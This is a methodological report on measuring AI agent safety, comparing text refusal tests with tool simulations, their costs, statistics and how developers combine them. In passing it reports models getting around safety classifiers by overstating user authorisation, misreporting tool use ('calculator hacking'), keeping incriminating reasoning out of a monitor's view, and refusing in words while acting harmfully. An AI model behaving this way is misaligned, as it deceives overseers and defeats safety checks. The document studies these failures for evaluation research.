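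A proper test would keep the models, tasks and scorer the same and vary only the environment. The delivery-robot experiment came close, but it changed the instructions as well as the timing. The hospital's testers could run their patient-records scenario once with a language model imitating the database and once with a working copy. If every assistant's unsafe rate doubled in the working copy, their order would stay the same, and the imitation would still be good enough for choosing between them. The testers would need the working copy to choose if the order changed.

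## Why few studies use both methods

How many studies use both methods depends on what counts as using both. If a simulation with an automatic scorer counts, nearly every team that builds a simulation uses both. But few experiments keep the models and requests the same and change only whether they measure the models' text or their actions.

### What is rare

Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 28 use rules for scoring, seven use LLM judges, and four use both. The remaining one, AgentHarm, also uses LLM judges. Software therefore supplies at least part of the verdict in all 40. Rules are four times as common as LLM judges by this count, although Li and colleagues call LLM judges the "dominant paradigm".

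Their catalogue can't show how many benchmarks also test text, because they excluded tests without agents, such as RealToxicityPrompts. Cartagena and Teixeira write that Yu and colleagues' survey of 210 safety benchmarks found none that scores text refusals and tool calls together.

The survey doesn't support such a definite statement. Yu and colleagues recorded nine features of each benchmark, such as whether its data are fixed and whether it relies on a single exchange. None of the nine concerns tools or joint scoring, so the sample could include a benchmark that scored both without the team having recorded it. (Cartagena and Teixeira cited an earlier version, which may have differed.) The sample also wasn't meant to be complete. The team searched titles and abstracts, saw no new patterns after about 160 benchmarks, and stopped at 210. This is a sensible way to find common patterns, but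 it can't reliably show that something doesn't exist. Their table includes AgentDojo and InjecAgent but neither AgentHarm nor ToolEmu.

Joint measurement seems to be rare, and AgentHarm shows how easily a team can miss the chance to do it. AgentHarm scored refusals and harm on the same runs but, as Cartagena and Teixeira point out, did not report how often the two occurred together. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4o refused 49 per cent of the time without a jailbreak and completed 48 to 55 per cent of the harmful tasks. If we take 48 per cent and treat both figures as shares of runs, the share with both could be anywhere from zero, if GPT-4o never refused in the runs where it did the harm, to 48 per cent, if it refused in all of them.

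Cartagena and Teixeira illustrate the problem with a model that refuses in 60 per cent of runs and completes the harm in 80 per cent. At least 40 per cent of the runs must contain both, because the shares add up to 140 per cent, so the paper is wrong to suggest that the overlap could be close to zero. Its general point still holds for many pairs of totals, including GPT-4o's.

Several other benchmarks make related comparisons. Cartagena and Teixeira report that on WDCT, models' words and deeds disagreed more than 30 per cent of the time, but the "deeds" were also text. PropensityBench compares what models appear to know about safety with the tools they choose, but doesn't score refusals. ODCV-Bench checks whether models recognise their own actions as unethical, which they did in up to 93.5 per cent of cases. Researchers are interested in gaps between what models say and do, though few have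 measured this one.

Counts based on abstracts would make studies that use both methods look rarer than they are. OpenTrain AI's *Cost + Simulation Env Metric Papers* (2026), a machine-tagged collection, labels all 12 of its papers as using simulation environments and only two as also using automatic metrics. Yet all 12 report cost, which software normally computes. The tagging relies on abstracts and metadata, so it misses scoring described only in the full text. It also applies the simulation label to a benchmark of audio recordings, perhaps because the abstract mentions "environmental sounds". Most of the papers are not about safety, so the count doesn't show how often safety studies use both methods.

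### What a run costs

Cost is the obvious explanation for why few studies use both methods. The prices below come from tests of agents' capabilities, not their safety, but the runs work the same way. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tests agents on websites, *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on a patient's behalf over long tasks, and *FutureSim* (2026) replays world events to see how agents adapt.

| Test | Agent or model | Runs | Total cost | Cost per run |
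|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebArena-Pro* | Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol | 300 | $166 | $0.55 |
| *WebArena-Pro* | GenericAgent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 300 | About $800 | $2.67 |
| *BABA-Bench* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 141 | $202 | $1.44 |
| *FutureSim* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | About $50 | $50 |
| *FutureSim* | Qwen3.6 Plus | 1 | About $150 | $150 |

Teams rarely run a test only once, so costs add up. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and notes that many practitioners could not afford dozens of passes during development. To avoid high charges for the most expensive models, the *FutureSim* team ran GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.6 through monthly subscriptions of about $220 each, because it thought that paying by usage might cost ten times as much. A study of whether two methods rank models alike also needs many models,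 and running 18 of them through 300 tasks would cost about $3,000 to $14,400 at *WebArena-Pro*'s prices.

Single calls to a model are far cheaper than agent runs. *FutureSim* uses an inexpensive model to match answers to outcomes, and more than 10,000 of these queries cost less than $50, or under half a cent each. If producing a chat answer and judging it each cost half a cent, a single-response test of 300 prompts would cost $3. Long answers from a leading model would cost more, but still far less than 300 agent runs.

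Cost may well explain why a team with a text test doesn't add a simulation, but it doesn't explain why a team that already has a simulation doesn't also send the same requests as plain text. Calculating the overlap for AgentHarm would have required only the verdicts its makers already had.

Simple simulations can also be cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira, who both describe themselves as independent researchers, got 17,420 usable runs with mock tools and a limit of ten turns per run. At *BABA-Bench*'s price per run, the same number would have cost about $25,000. Realism is the expensive part, so cost may do more to explain why studies that use both methods rely on mock tools than why such studies are rare.

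These prices leave out the labour of building an environment, for which good figures are harder to find. Li and colleagues report that evaluation takes about 15 minutes with ToolEmu and about 8 hours with a real sandbox. They don't say how many test cases this covers, or whether the hours were spent building the sandbox or running it. The comparison is also second-hand and dates from when ToolEmu used GPT-4 to imitate the tools. Coding agents have probably made sandboxes quicker to build since then. The comparison gives some reason to expect imitated tools to be faster, but the 32-to-1 ratio is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

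Scoring also takes labour. For each of their six domains, Cartagena and Teixeira had to write four or five tools and define which calls were forbidden. They checked these definitions with 779 small software tests. Yu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers nevertheless rates interactive or multi-agent evaluation as only medium effort, and reserves the highest rating for work such as monitoring how often harmful requests occur in real use. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a competent team could manage such an evaluation.

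### Three hundred runs that are worth 55

A simulation also needs more runs than its designers might expect. If an agent fails at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, makes that chance equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

For 300 runs, this gives the 1 per cent limit mentioned earlier for the hospital assistant. But the calculation is valid only if the runs are independent, and simulated runs often aren't. The hospital's testers would probably write 30 scenarios and run each ten times. If the assistant responds safely to the junior researcher with the deadline once, it will probably do so again, so the testers learn less from the tenth run of that scenario than from the first run of a new one.

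Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, r, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones and 1 if every repeat gives the same result. With m runs per scenario and n runs in total:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, the hospital's 300 runs give as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent runs. If none of the 300 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. With 2,000 improper requests a year, that could mean more than 100 leaks, compared with 20 if all the runs were independent.

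More repeats would hardly help, because the effective number of runs could never exceed 30/0.5, or 60, however many times the testers ran the 30 scenarios. To get back to a limit of 1 per cent with ten repeats each, they would need 165 scenarios and 1,650 runs. At *WebArena-Pro*'s prices, the runs would cost between about $900 and $4,400 per model. Writing the scenarios would probably cost much more. If each took one person a working day to write and check, all 165 would take about eight months.

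The value of 0.5 for r is an assumption, and testers can't confirm it if no run fails, because there is no data on whether failures would have clustered in a few scenarios. They would have to estimate r from another model or an earlier version that did fail sometimes. The formula is also only a rough guide when failures are very rare.

Clustering affects the published joint studies too. Cartagena and Teixeira planned 2,268 harmful runs for each model, using only 42 scenarios and running each one 54 times with different prompts, wordings and levels of monitoring. If r were 0.5, those runs would provide about as much information about new scenarios as 82 independent runs. The paper's confidence intervals treat every run as independent, so they are probably too narrow for generalising beyond the 42 scenarios. Clustering affects the comparisons between system prompts less, because every prompt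 was tested on the same scenarios.

All this makes a joint study hard to do well, but it probably isn't what stops people from trying. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yu and colleagues found that 94 per cent of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Researchers who don't calculate how many runs they need are unlikely to be deterred by a high number.

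### Scores in different units

Researchers can't always avoid running both methods by taking a text score from one paper and a simulation score from another, because the scores often measure different things, even when they share a name. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and their metric definitions. Some attack success rates count every successful jailbreak, while others count each successful strategy only once or measure how severe the result was. "Safety score" means strict avoidance of leaks in one benchmark and a weighted judgement of medical safety in another. A "refusal" measure may reward a model for declining harmful requests, accepting harmless ones or admitting that it doesn't know.

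Solanke gives examples of these clashes but concedes that a systematic count would strengthen the case, so it isn't clear what share of the 195 benchmarks the clashes affect.

Simulations also differ in what they measure. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 16 check for a specific forbidden action, 10 score the outcome of the whole task, 11 look for patterns across scenarios, and three are meant to measure an underlying disposition. A text test that reports the share of prompts refused has no obvious counterpart in the last two groups. If the hospital read that an assistant refused 95 per cent of improper requests in a text test and had a "misalignment rate" of 12 per cent in a simulation, it couldn't tell whether the results agreed.

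This problem mostly affects people who try to combine results after publication. A team that designs both tests can choose one event, such as the unauthorised export of patient records, and define how each test will detect it.

### Timing, communities and rewards

Agent-safety tests are also new. Li and colleagues found two benchmarks from 2023 and the sharpest growth in 2025, whereas publication in Solanke's wider catalogue peaked in 2023, with 57 benchmarks. Many researchers therefore built their text tests when there were few agent tests to compare them with. This probably explains part of the shortage of joint studies, and it fits with most of them appearing in 2025 and 2026. If it is the main reason, the shortage should ease on its own.

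Adding a second method to an older study can also be difficult. Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale, along with 96 of the datasets. Stale code may still run, but it may need repair before another team can use it. The original model may also have been updated or withdrawn, in which case a new simulation would test a different model from the one that produced the old text scores. These problems could prevent a follow-up study, though there is no count of studies they have prevented, and they wouldn't stop a team from running both tests in the same week.

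Another possible reason is that different people build the two kinds of test. *EvalSafetyGap* describes research on the validity of benchmarks and research on failures of alignment as "typically developed in parallel", but either group might use text tests or simulations. Li and colleagues left text tests out of their catalogue, which is slightly more relevant, but any review has to limit its scope. Cartagena and Teixeira adapted three of the seven harmful scenarios in each domain from HarmBench, a text benchmark, which suggests some contact between the people who build the two kinds of test. Counting how often papers on each kind of test cite papers on the other would be a better check.

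Researchers may also gain more from publishing a new benchmark than from checking an old one. This is a conjecture, but it is plausible because a careful comparison takes months and may show only that two tests roughly agree. AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues used with a search for refusal phrases, has more than 2,600 citations according to Solanke, although its paper is still an unreviewed preprint. But one famous example doesn't show what journals or employers reward, and AdvBench may owe its citations to the jailbreak method published with it.

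### Whether a study needs both

Many studies don't need both methods. The 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed include a test of bias in face recognition, a benchmark based on videos of road accidents and a study of vulnerable software packages. None of these involves a model that could refuse in words and then call a tool. A chatbot that can't call tools doesn't need a test of its tool calls either. Even a proper count of the share of all safety benchmarks that use both methods would therefore be misleading, because the relevant studies are those whose results people apply to agents.

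Even for agents, the two methods can measure different things. A developer who wants to know whether last week's training made a model more willing to write dangerous instructions can use a text test alone. A security team can use just a simulation to check whether a hospital's database blocks a forbidden export. Both would learn little from adding the other method, and it would take extra work.

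This reply fails when someone uses a result from one method to support a claim about what the other measures. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to describe malware but will run a command that downloads and launches it. A text test would record only the refusal, which could badly mislead a buyer. The hospital takes the same risk if it relies on chat scores to choose an assistant with access to patient records. It also needs either a simulation or evidence, from similar models and requests, that chat scores predict what the assistant does.

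A study can use both methods and report their scores separately. Averaging the scores might make an assistant with a good text score and a bad simulation score look acceptable, hiding the disagreement that the hospital most needs to know about.

### Cheaper scenarios

The labour of writing scenarios may be the easiest obstacle to reduce, and tools such as Petri already automate much of it. Text tests went through a similar change earlier. Yu and colleagues note that language models wrote most of the prompts in AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and that people then reviewed the prompts.

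Checking test cases has also become cheap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in existing benchmarks, at an average of $0.40 to $0.80 per task. At that rate, auditing 500 tasks would cost roughly $200 to $400, much less than most people would charge to read them carefully. This doesn't include the cost of writing the tasks, and an automated check may miss faults that a person would notice.

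Teams can also spread the cost of an environment over several uses. *WebArena-Pro* suggests using its websites to train agents as well as test them, and changing the pages to test resistance to prompt injection. A safety team that borrowed such an environment would only need to write the harmful requests and the state checks. It could also send the same requests to the model in chat for a few dollars more.

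Automation won't make the runs themselves cheaper, because their price depends mainly on the model and the length of the task. It also may not fix the problem of clustered runs. A language model asked for 300 hospital scenarios could easily produce ten versions each of 30 plots, with different names and deadlines. If results for versions of the same plot had a correlation of 0.5, running every scenario once would again give only as much information as about 55 independent runs.

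## Ways to combine the two methods

Scenarios that take fewer resources make it easier to run both kinds of test, but a team still has to decide how to combine the results. The matched requests described earlier measure how much text and tool results differ. Other designs use the two methods together to get a better answer than either gives alone. The best design depends on the claim the team wants to support.

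### Several scorers for one run

In layered scoring, several scorers examine the same trajectory. A state check runs first because it takes little compute and gives repeatable results. An LLM judge then looks for harms that the state check's rules miss. People review the runs where the two results differ, along with a random sample of the others.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) applied a state check and a GPT-4.1 judge to seven models. The judge counted unfinished attempts at harm as unsafe, while the state check counted only harm that left a trace in the final state. The rates below for four of the models cover only runs in which the judge found that the agent got far enough to encounter the danger.

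| Model | Unsafe according to the judge | Unsafe according to the state check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% |

The judge rated o3-mini the least safe of the seven models, while the state check gave it the lowest unsafe rate. Weaker agents probably attempted many harmful actions that they failed to complete. The two methods gave matching totals for Claude Sonnet 4 but flagged partly different runs. In 15 per cent of its runs, the judge rated the run safe but the state check found actual harm. Counting a run as unsafe whenever either method flagged it would raise Claude's rate from 49 to at least 64 per cent.

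The paper reports that two human experts agreed with each other on 94 per cent of the 100 GPT-4o runs they labelled. This figure does not measure the accuracy of the judge's scoring. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 39.1 per cent of runs. People called 71.7 per cent of the runs unsafe and the judge only 35.9 per cent, so it missed at least half of the unsafe ones. It often treated a login error or a failed tool call as evidence that the agent had never reached the danger.

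Vijayvargiya and colleagues also give a lower disagreement rate, 24.7 per cent, for runs that people did not class as failures. This doesn't fit their other figures. People called 90.4 per cent of those runs unsafe and the judge called 45.2 per cent unsafe, so the two must have disagreed on at least 45 per cent. The 24.7 per cent figure may leave out runs that only the judge classed as failures.

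*LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, did compare its judge with people. Two annotators agreed on 210 of 216 runs, and the judge agreed with them on 202 of those 210, or 96 per cent. Leaving out the six disputed runs removes some of the hardest cases, but counting all six as errors by the judge would only lower its agreement to 94 per cent. One likely reason for the better result is that each case has a written safety criterion. The hospital could do the same by stating exactly who may see which records in each scenario.

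Layered scoring fails when all the automatic scorers make the same mistake. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 runs, and the state check and the judge disagree on 80. People can settle those 80, but another 900 runs have two "safe" verdicts. If 3 per cent of these are really unsafe, a reviewer who reads only the disagreements will miss all 27 failures. A reviewer who also reads 100 of the 900, picked at random, has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

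The rules can also bias the results towards one model. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that a good state check often takes several rounds of revision based on what agents do. Rules revised using one model's runs may detect that model's failures more reliably than another model's.

### Simulating only what fails in text

Testers can save money by sending every request to the model in chat and simulating only those that get an unsafe answer. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 improper requests and 5 per cent get an unsafe answer in chat. At *WebArena-Pro*'s prices, simulating those 500 would cost about $275 to $1,335, compared with $5,500 to $26,700 for all 10,000.

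The flaw is that most of the unsafe requests may be among those that are not flagged. In this invented example, the simulation would find 60 per cent of the flagged requests unsafe and 10 per cent of the rest.

| Chat answer | Requests | Unsafe in simulation | Simulated under screening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 500 | 300 (60%) | Yes |
| Safe | 9,500 | 950 (10%) | No |
| All | 10,000 | 1,250 (12.5%) | Only 500 |

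The true unsafe rate is 12.5 per cent, but the screened test finds only 300 failures, or 3 per cent of all requests. It misses 950 of the 1,250 unsafe cases (76 per cent) because there are 19 times as many unflagged requests as flagged ones, and they are still a sixth as likely to lead to harm. For screening to miss less than a tenth of the unsafe cases here, the unsafe rate among unflagged requests would have to be below about 0.35 per cent, and the hospital can't know whether it is without simulating some of them.

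Screening, or simulating only the requests that a model answers in chat, can miss many unsafe tool runs. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, it would have missed between 35 and 72 per cent of them, depending on the model. It would also have reversed the safety ranking of two models. Screening would have found unsafe tool calls on about 23 per cent of all requests for Mistral 7B and 15 per cent for Qwen3-14B, while the full tool test found 35 and 54 per cent, respectively. Qwen looks safer under screening because it refuses more often in chat, so fewer of its requests reach the simulation.

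Screening is still a quick way to find failures to study, although it doesn't measure how common they are. In the hospital example, 60 per cent of the screened simulations would reveal a failure, compared with 12.5 per cent of simulations chosen at random.

### Sampling both groups

The testers can fix the flaw by simulating some requests from each group and weighting the results by the size of the group. Suppose they pick 100 flagged and 100 unflagged requests at random and find 60 and 10 unsafe runs. Pooling them would give a rate of 35 per cent, which is far too high because flagged requests make up half the sample but only a twentieth of the total. Weighting gives:

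estimated rate = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples, is:

√(0.05² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.95² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 7 to 18 per cent. If the hospital tested two assistants this way with separate samples, it could reliably tell them apart only when their rates differed by about eight percentage points or more.

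About 99 per cent of the variance comes from the unflagged group, so an equal split is a poor way to estimate the overall failure rate. Simulating 200 requests picked at random from all 10,000 would give a smaller standard error of 2.3 percentage points, and the best split, about 16 flagged and 184 unflagged, would give 2.2. But the equal split would reveal about 70 failures for developers to examine, compared with 28 for the best split and 25 for the random sample. The right choice depends on whether the hospital mainly wants to estimate the failure rate or to find examples of failures.

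This design can miss rare failures among the 9,500 unflagged requests. Even if all 100 requests simulated from that group were safe, up to 3 per cent of the group, or about 280 requests, could still be unsafe. The calculation also assumes that the 200 simulated requests are separate scenarios.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine a few expensive measurements with many cheap ones. Researchers mostly use it to combine human labels with an LLM judge's scores, and Fiedler's test of scorer corrections included a version of it. The same method works with simulations as the expensive measurement and text tests as the cheap one. Adapted to this case, the formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) is:

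estimate = λ × (average text score of the requests without a simulation) + average of (simulation verdict − λ × text score) over the simulated requests

Both scores are 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and λ sets how much the text scores count. If λ is 0, the estimate is just the average of the simulations. Otherwise, the text scores correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose the hospital simulates 200 requests picked at random and finds 13.5 per cent unsafe, but 7 per cent of the sample had unsafe chat answers, compared with 5 per cent of the other requests. The sample probably contains too many dangerous requests. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is:

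0.5 × 0.05 + (0.135 − 0.5 × 0.07) = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent

The weighted estimate is a special case of the general formula. When the sample is random and the text score is yes-or-no, setting λ to the difference between the two groups' unsafe rates gives the same result as weighting the groups by size. The general formula can also use a text score with many levels, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 1.

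For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the text test is badly biased. The text test's quality affects only how much precision the hospital gains. In this example, the standard error falls only from 2.3 to 2.2 points with λ at 0.5, and doesn't fall at all with λ at 1.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures the benefit by effective sample size, the number of expensive measurements that would give the same precision without the cheap ones. Here it is about 224, so nearly 10,000 chat answers add as much precision as 24 extra simulations. At the prices used earlier, the chat answers would cost about $100 and the 24 simulations between $13 and $64. The hospital would do better to run the extra simulations, unless it already had the chat answers or the scenarios were expensive to write. If the correlation between text and simulation verdicts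 were 0.8 instead of 0.33, the effective sample size would be about 540 and the text test would be well worth its price.

The method assumes that the simulated and unsimulated requests are random samples from the same population and that the text scorer stays the same throughout. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) says that most applications also assume that earlier results don't affect which cases the testers choose next. A team that sees a few alarming exports and then simulates more requests like them would break this assumption. Newer versions allow such choices but must account for how the cases were selected. The usual confidence intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when the simulations contain only a few failures.

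Using badly scaled automatic scores can give a much worse estimate than ignoring them. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested the method on human preferences between models' answers, using 100 human labels. The basic version had a typical error of about 70 percentage points in estimating how often a model won, compared with 3.8 points from the labels alone. This suggests that the raw scores were on a much wider scale than the outcomes, which ran from 0 to 1. Calibrating the scores first reduced the error to 3.7 points, barely better than the labels alone. The hospital should therefore also calculate the simulation-only estimate, and be suspicious if it differs greatly from the combined one.

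### Checking both methods against real use

All these designs treat the simulation as the more accurate measurement, which it may not be. Testers can check this by comparing both methods with evidence from actual use, such as replayed conversations, incident records or a monitored pilot deployment.

The most detailed published check is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. They took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used LLM judges to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and forecast how often each kind would occur after release. The researchers then ran the same judges on real conversations with the released model.

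Despite its name, this "deployment simulation" is closer to what this report calls a single-response test, because the model writes one reply and the user never answers. Unusually, the prompts are a random sample of real ones. When GPT-5.2 had to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and at least 98.9 per cent of traditional tests.

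The team compared the forecasts with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused trouble before. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts in seven (54 per cent).

The gap is partly due to how the team counted ties. Every model scored zero on the challenging prompts about extremism, so the test predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. This accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. When these prompts did predict a direction, they were right seven times out of ten.

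Forecasting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, forecasts from replayed conversations did no better on the main overall measure than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, rather than to changes in what users asked.

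The GPT-5.4 forecasts were frozen before the outcomes were examined, which makes the test more convincing, although the forecasts had been revised after the model's release. The same judges scored both the forecasts and the real conversations, so if a judge consistently misses some kind of deception, the forecast could match the outcome perfectly and both would be wrong.

The team also replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. This was a full simulation, because another model imitated the tools. That model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. With these resources, a GPT-5.4 judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Without them, the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6 per cent of the time.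 The hospital could likewise replay staff requests against a copy of its database from the day of each request.

Replaying conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest using the weighted sampling described above, which selects more of the conversations likely to cause failures and then corrects for that selection. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask once a model gains new abilities.

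Outside testers usually have no access to private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, suggest using public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right 64 per cent of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, which is better than guessing but too weak to settle a close comparison.

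Incident records can show that a test missed something, but they can't provide a failure rate because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many similar requests ended safely. Testers can recreate each incident as both a text test and a simulation to see which would have given a warning. AISI based its supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra on earlier incidents, so those incidents aren't independent evidence that the test predicts new ones.

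In a monitored pilot, a small group uses the real system while people or software watch it. The hospital might let a tenth of its staff use the assistant for a month and hold every export for approval. If the whole hospital makes 2,000 improper requests a year, about 17 would occur during the pilot. An assistant that fails on 12.5 per cent of such requests would have about a 10 per cent chance of handling all 17 correctly. A short pilot can expose unexpected problems, but it is too small to confirm a low failure rate.

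### What developers publish and act on

Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, usually include both kinds of result, but in separate sections and for different requests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside analysis, notes that Opus 4.8 avoided facilitating harm on 97.98 per cent of single-turn harmful requests. The card also reports conversations in which a simulated adversary gradually pushes for something dangerous. Because the requests differ, readers can't tell how often the model would have given in to gradual pressure on requests it refused in the first test.

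Anthropic's broadest simulation is its behavioural audit, in which one model runs the scenario and another scores it, as in Petri. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, each model is tested in 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In one recent card, Anthropic lists this audit as "primary behavioral evidence" together with reports from pilot use, automated monitoring of internal use and a review of training data.

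Monitoring can help developers choose what to simulate next. The audit in the Mythos 5.1 system card rated the model slightly worse than Opus 5 overall. Anthropic also reports that monitoring of internal use caught rare cases of the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

OpenAI monitors its own staff's coding agents with a system that reviews tens of millions of interactions (AiNews, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*). For the September 2026 launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports results on challenging requests from real use, agentic tests and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

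Some of this fall in flags could be a fall in visible misbehaviour only, if the monitor relied partly on the model's written reasoning. The same overview says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Transformer reports a similar warning from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Because Astra often recognised Apollo's tests, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

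The main release decision for Astra depended on interactive tests of what the model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* cites evidence of its cyber capability, including a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 more recent flaws and had experts assess it against a hardened browser and operating system. The company concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in its risk framework and strengthened its protections before release. The overview cites the challenging-request results as evidence that Astra behaves more safely than Sol, but does not link them to these protections.

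OpenAI runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Anthropic bases its judgement of overall risk on the areas covered by its scaling policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Companies thus combine the two methods mainly by judgement. This is reasonable when the evidence is so varied, but it makes their decisions hard for outsiders to check.

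### Which design suits which claim

The table matches the three kinds of claim from the start to the designs that can support them.

| Claim | Suitable design | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "This model failed here" | Layered scoring of the run, with text screening as a quick way to find candidates | The scorer misread the log, or real software would have blocked the action |
| "Model A is safer than model B" | The same random or weighted sample of requests for both models, with layered scoring checked on each | The scorers make different errors on the two models, or the sample is too small |
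| "This model is safe enough to deploy" | Weighted sampling to estimate a failure rate, then a check against replayed use and a monitored pilot | Rare disasters and new uses that appear in none of the data |

Li and colleagues call for minimum reporting standards for agent-safety tests, and Wang and colleagues want every safety score to come with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models the testers ran. A study that uses both methods should report at least:

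- the harmful event, and how each method detects it, including whether attempts count;
- the model versions, system prompts, tools and number of attempts per request;
- how the team chose requests for simulation, the number of separate scenarios, and any weights;
- for matched requests, how many were unsafe in text only, in simulation only, in both and in neither;
- each scorer's errors against human labels, separately for each model, and the treatment of failed or unusable runs;
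- how much legitimate work each model completed;
- the risks that the tests leave out, and any forecasts that turned out wrong in real use.

Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks (34 per cent) specify which risks they don't cover. They also recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" rather than a probability.

Publishing the inputs also lets readers catch mistakes. Yu and colleagues estimate how often Claude 3 Haiku would answer harmful requests in real use, and their table puts the rate for violence at about ten times the rate for sexual content. But their formula and inputs give a lower rate for violence (about 0.15 per cent of queries) than for sexual content (about 0.9 per cent).
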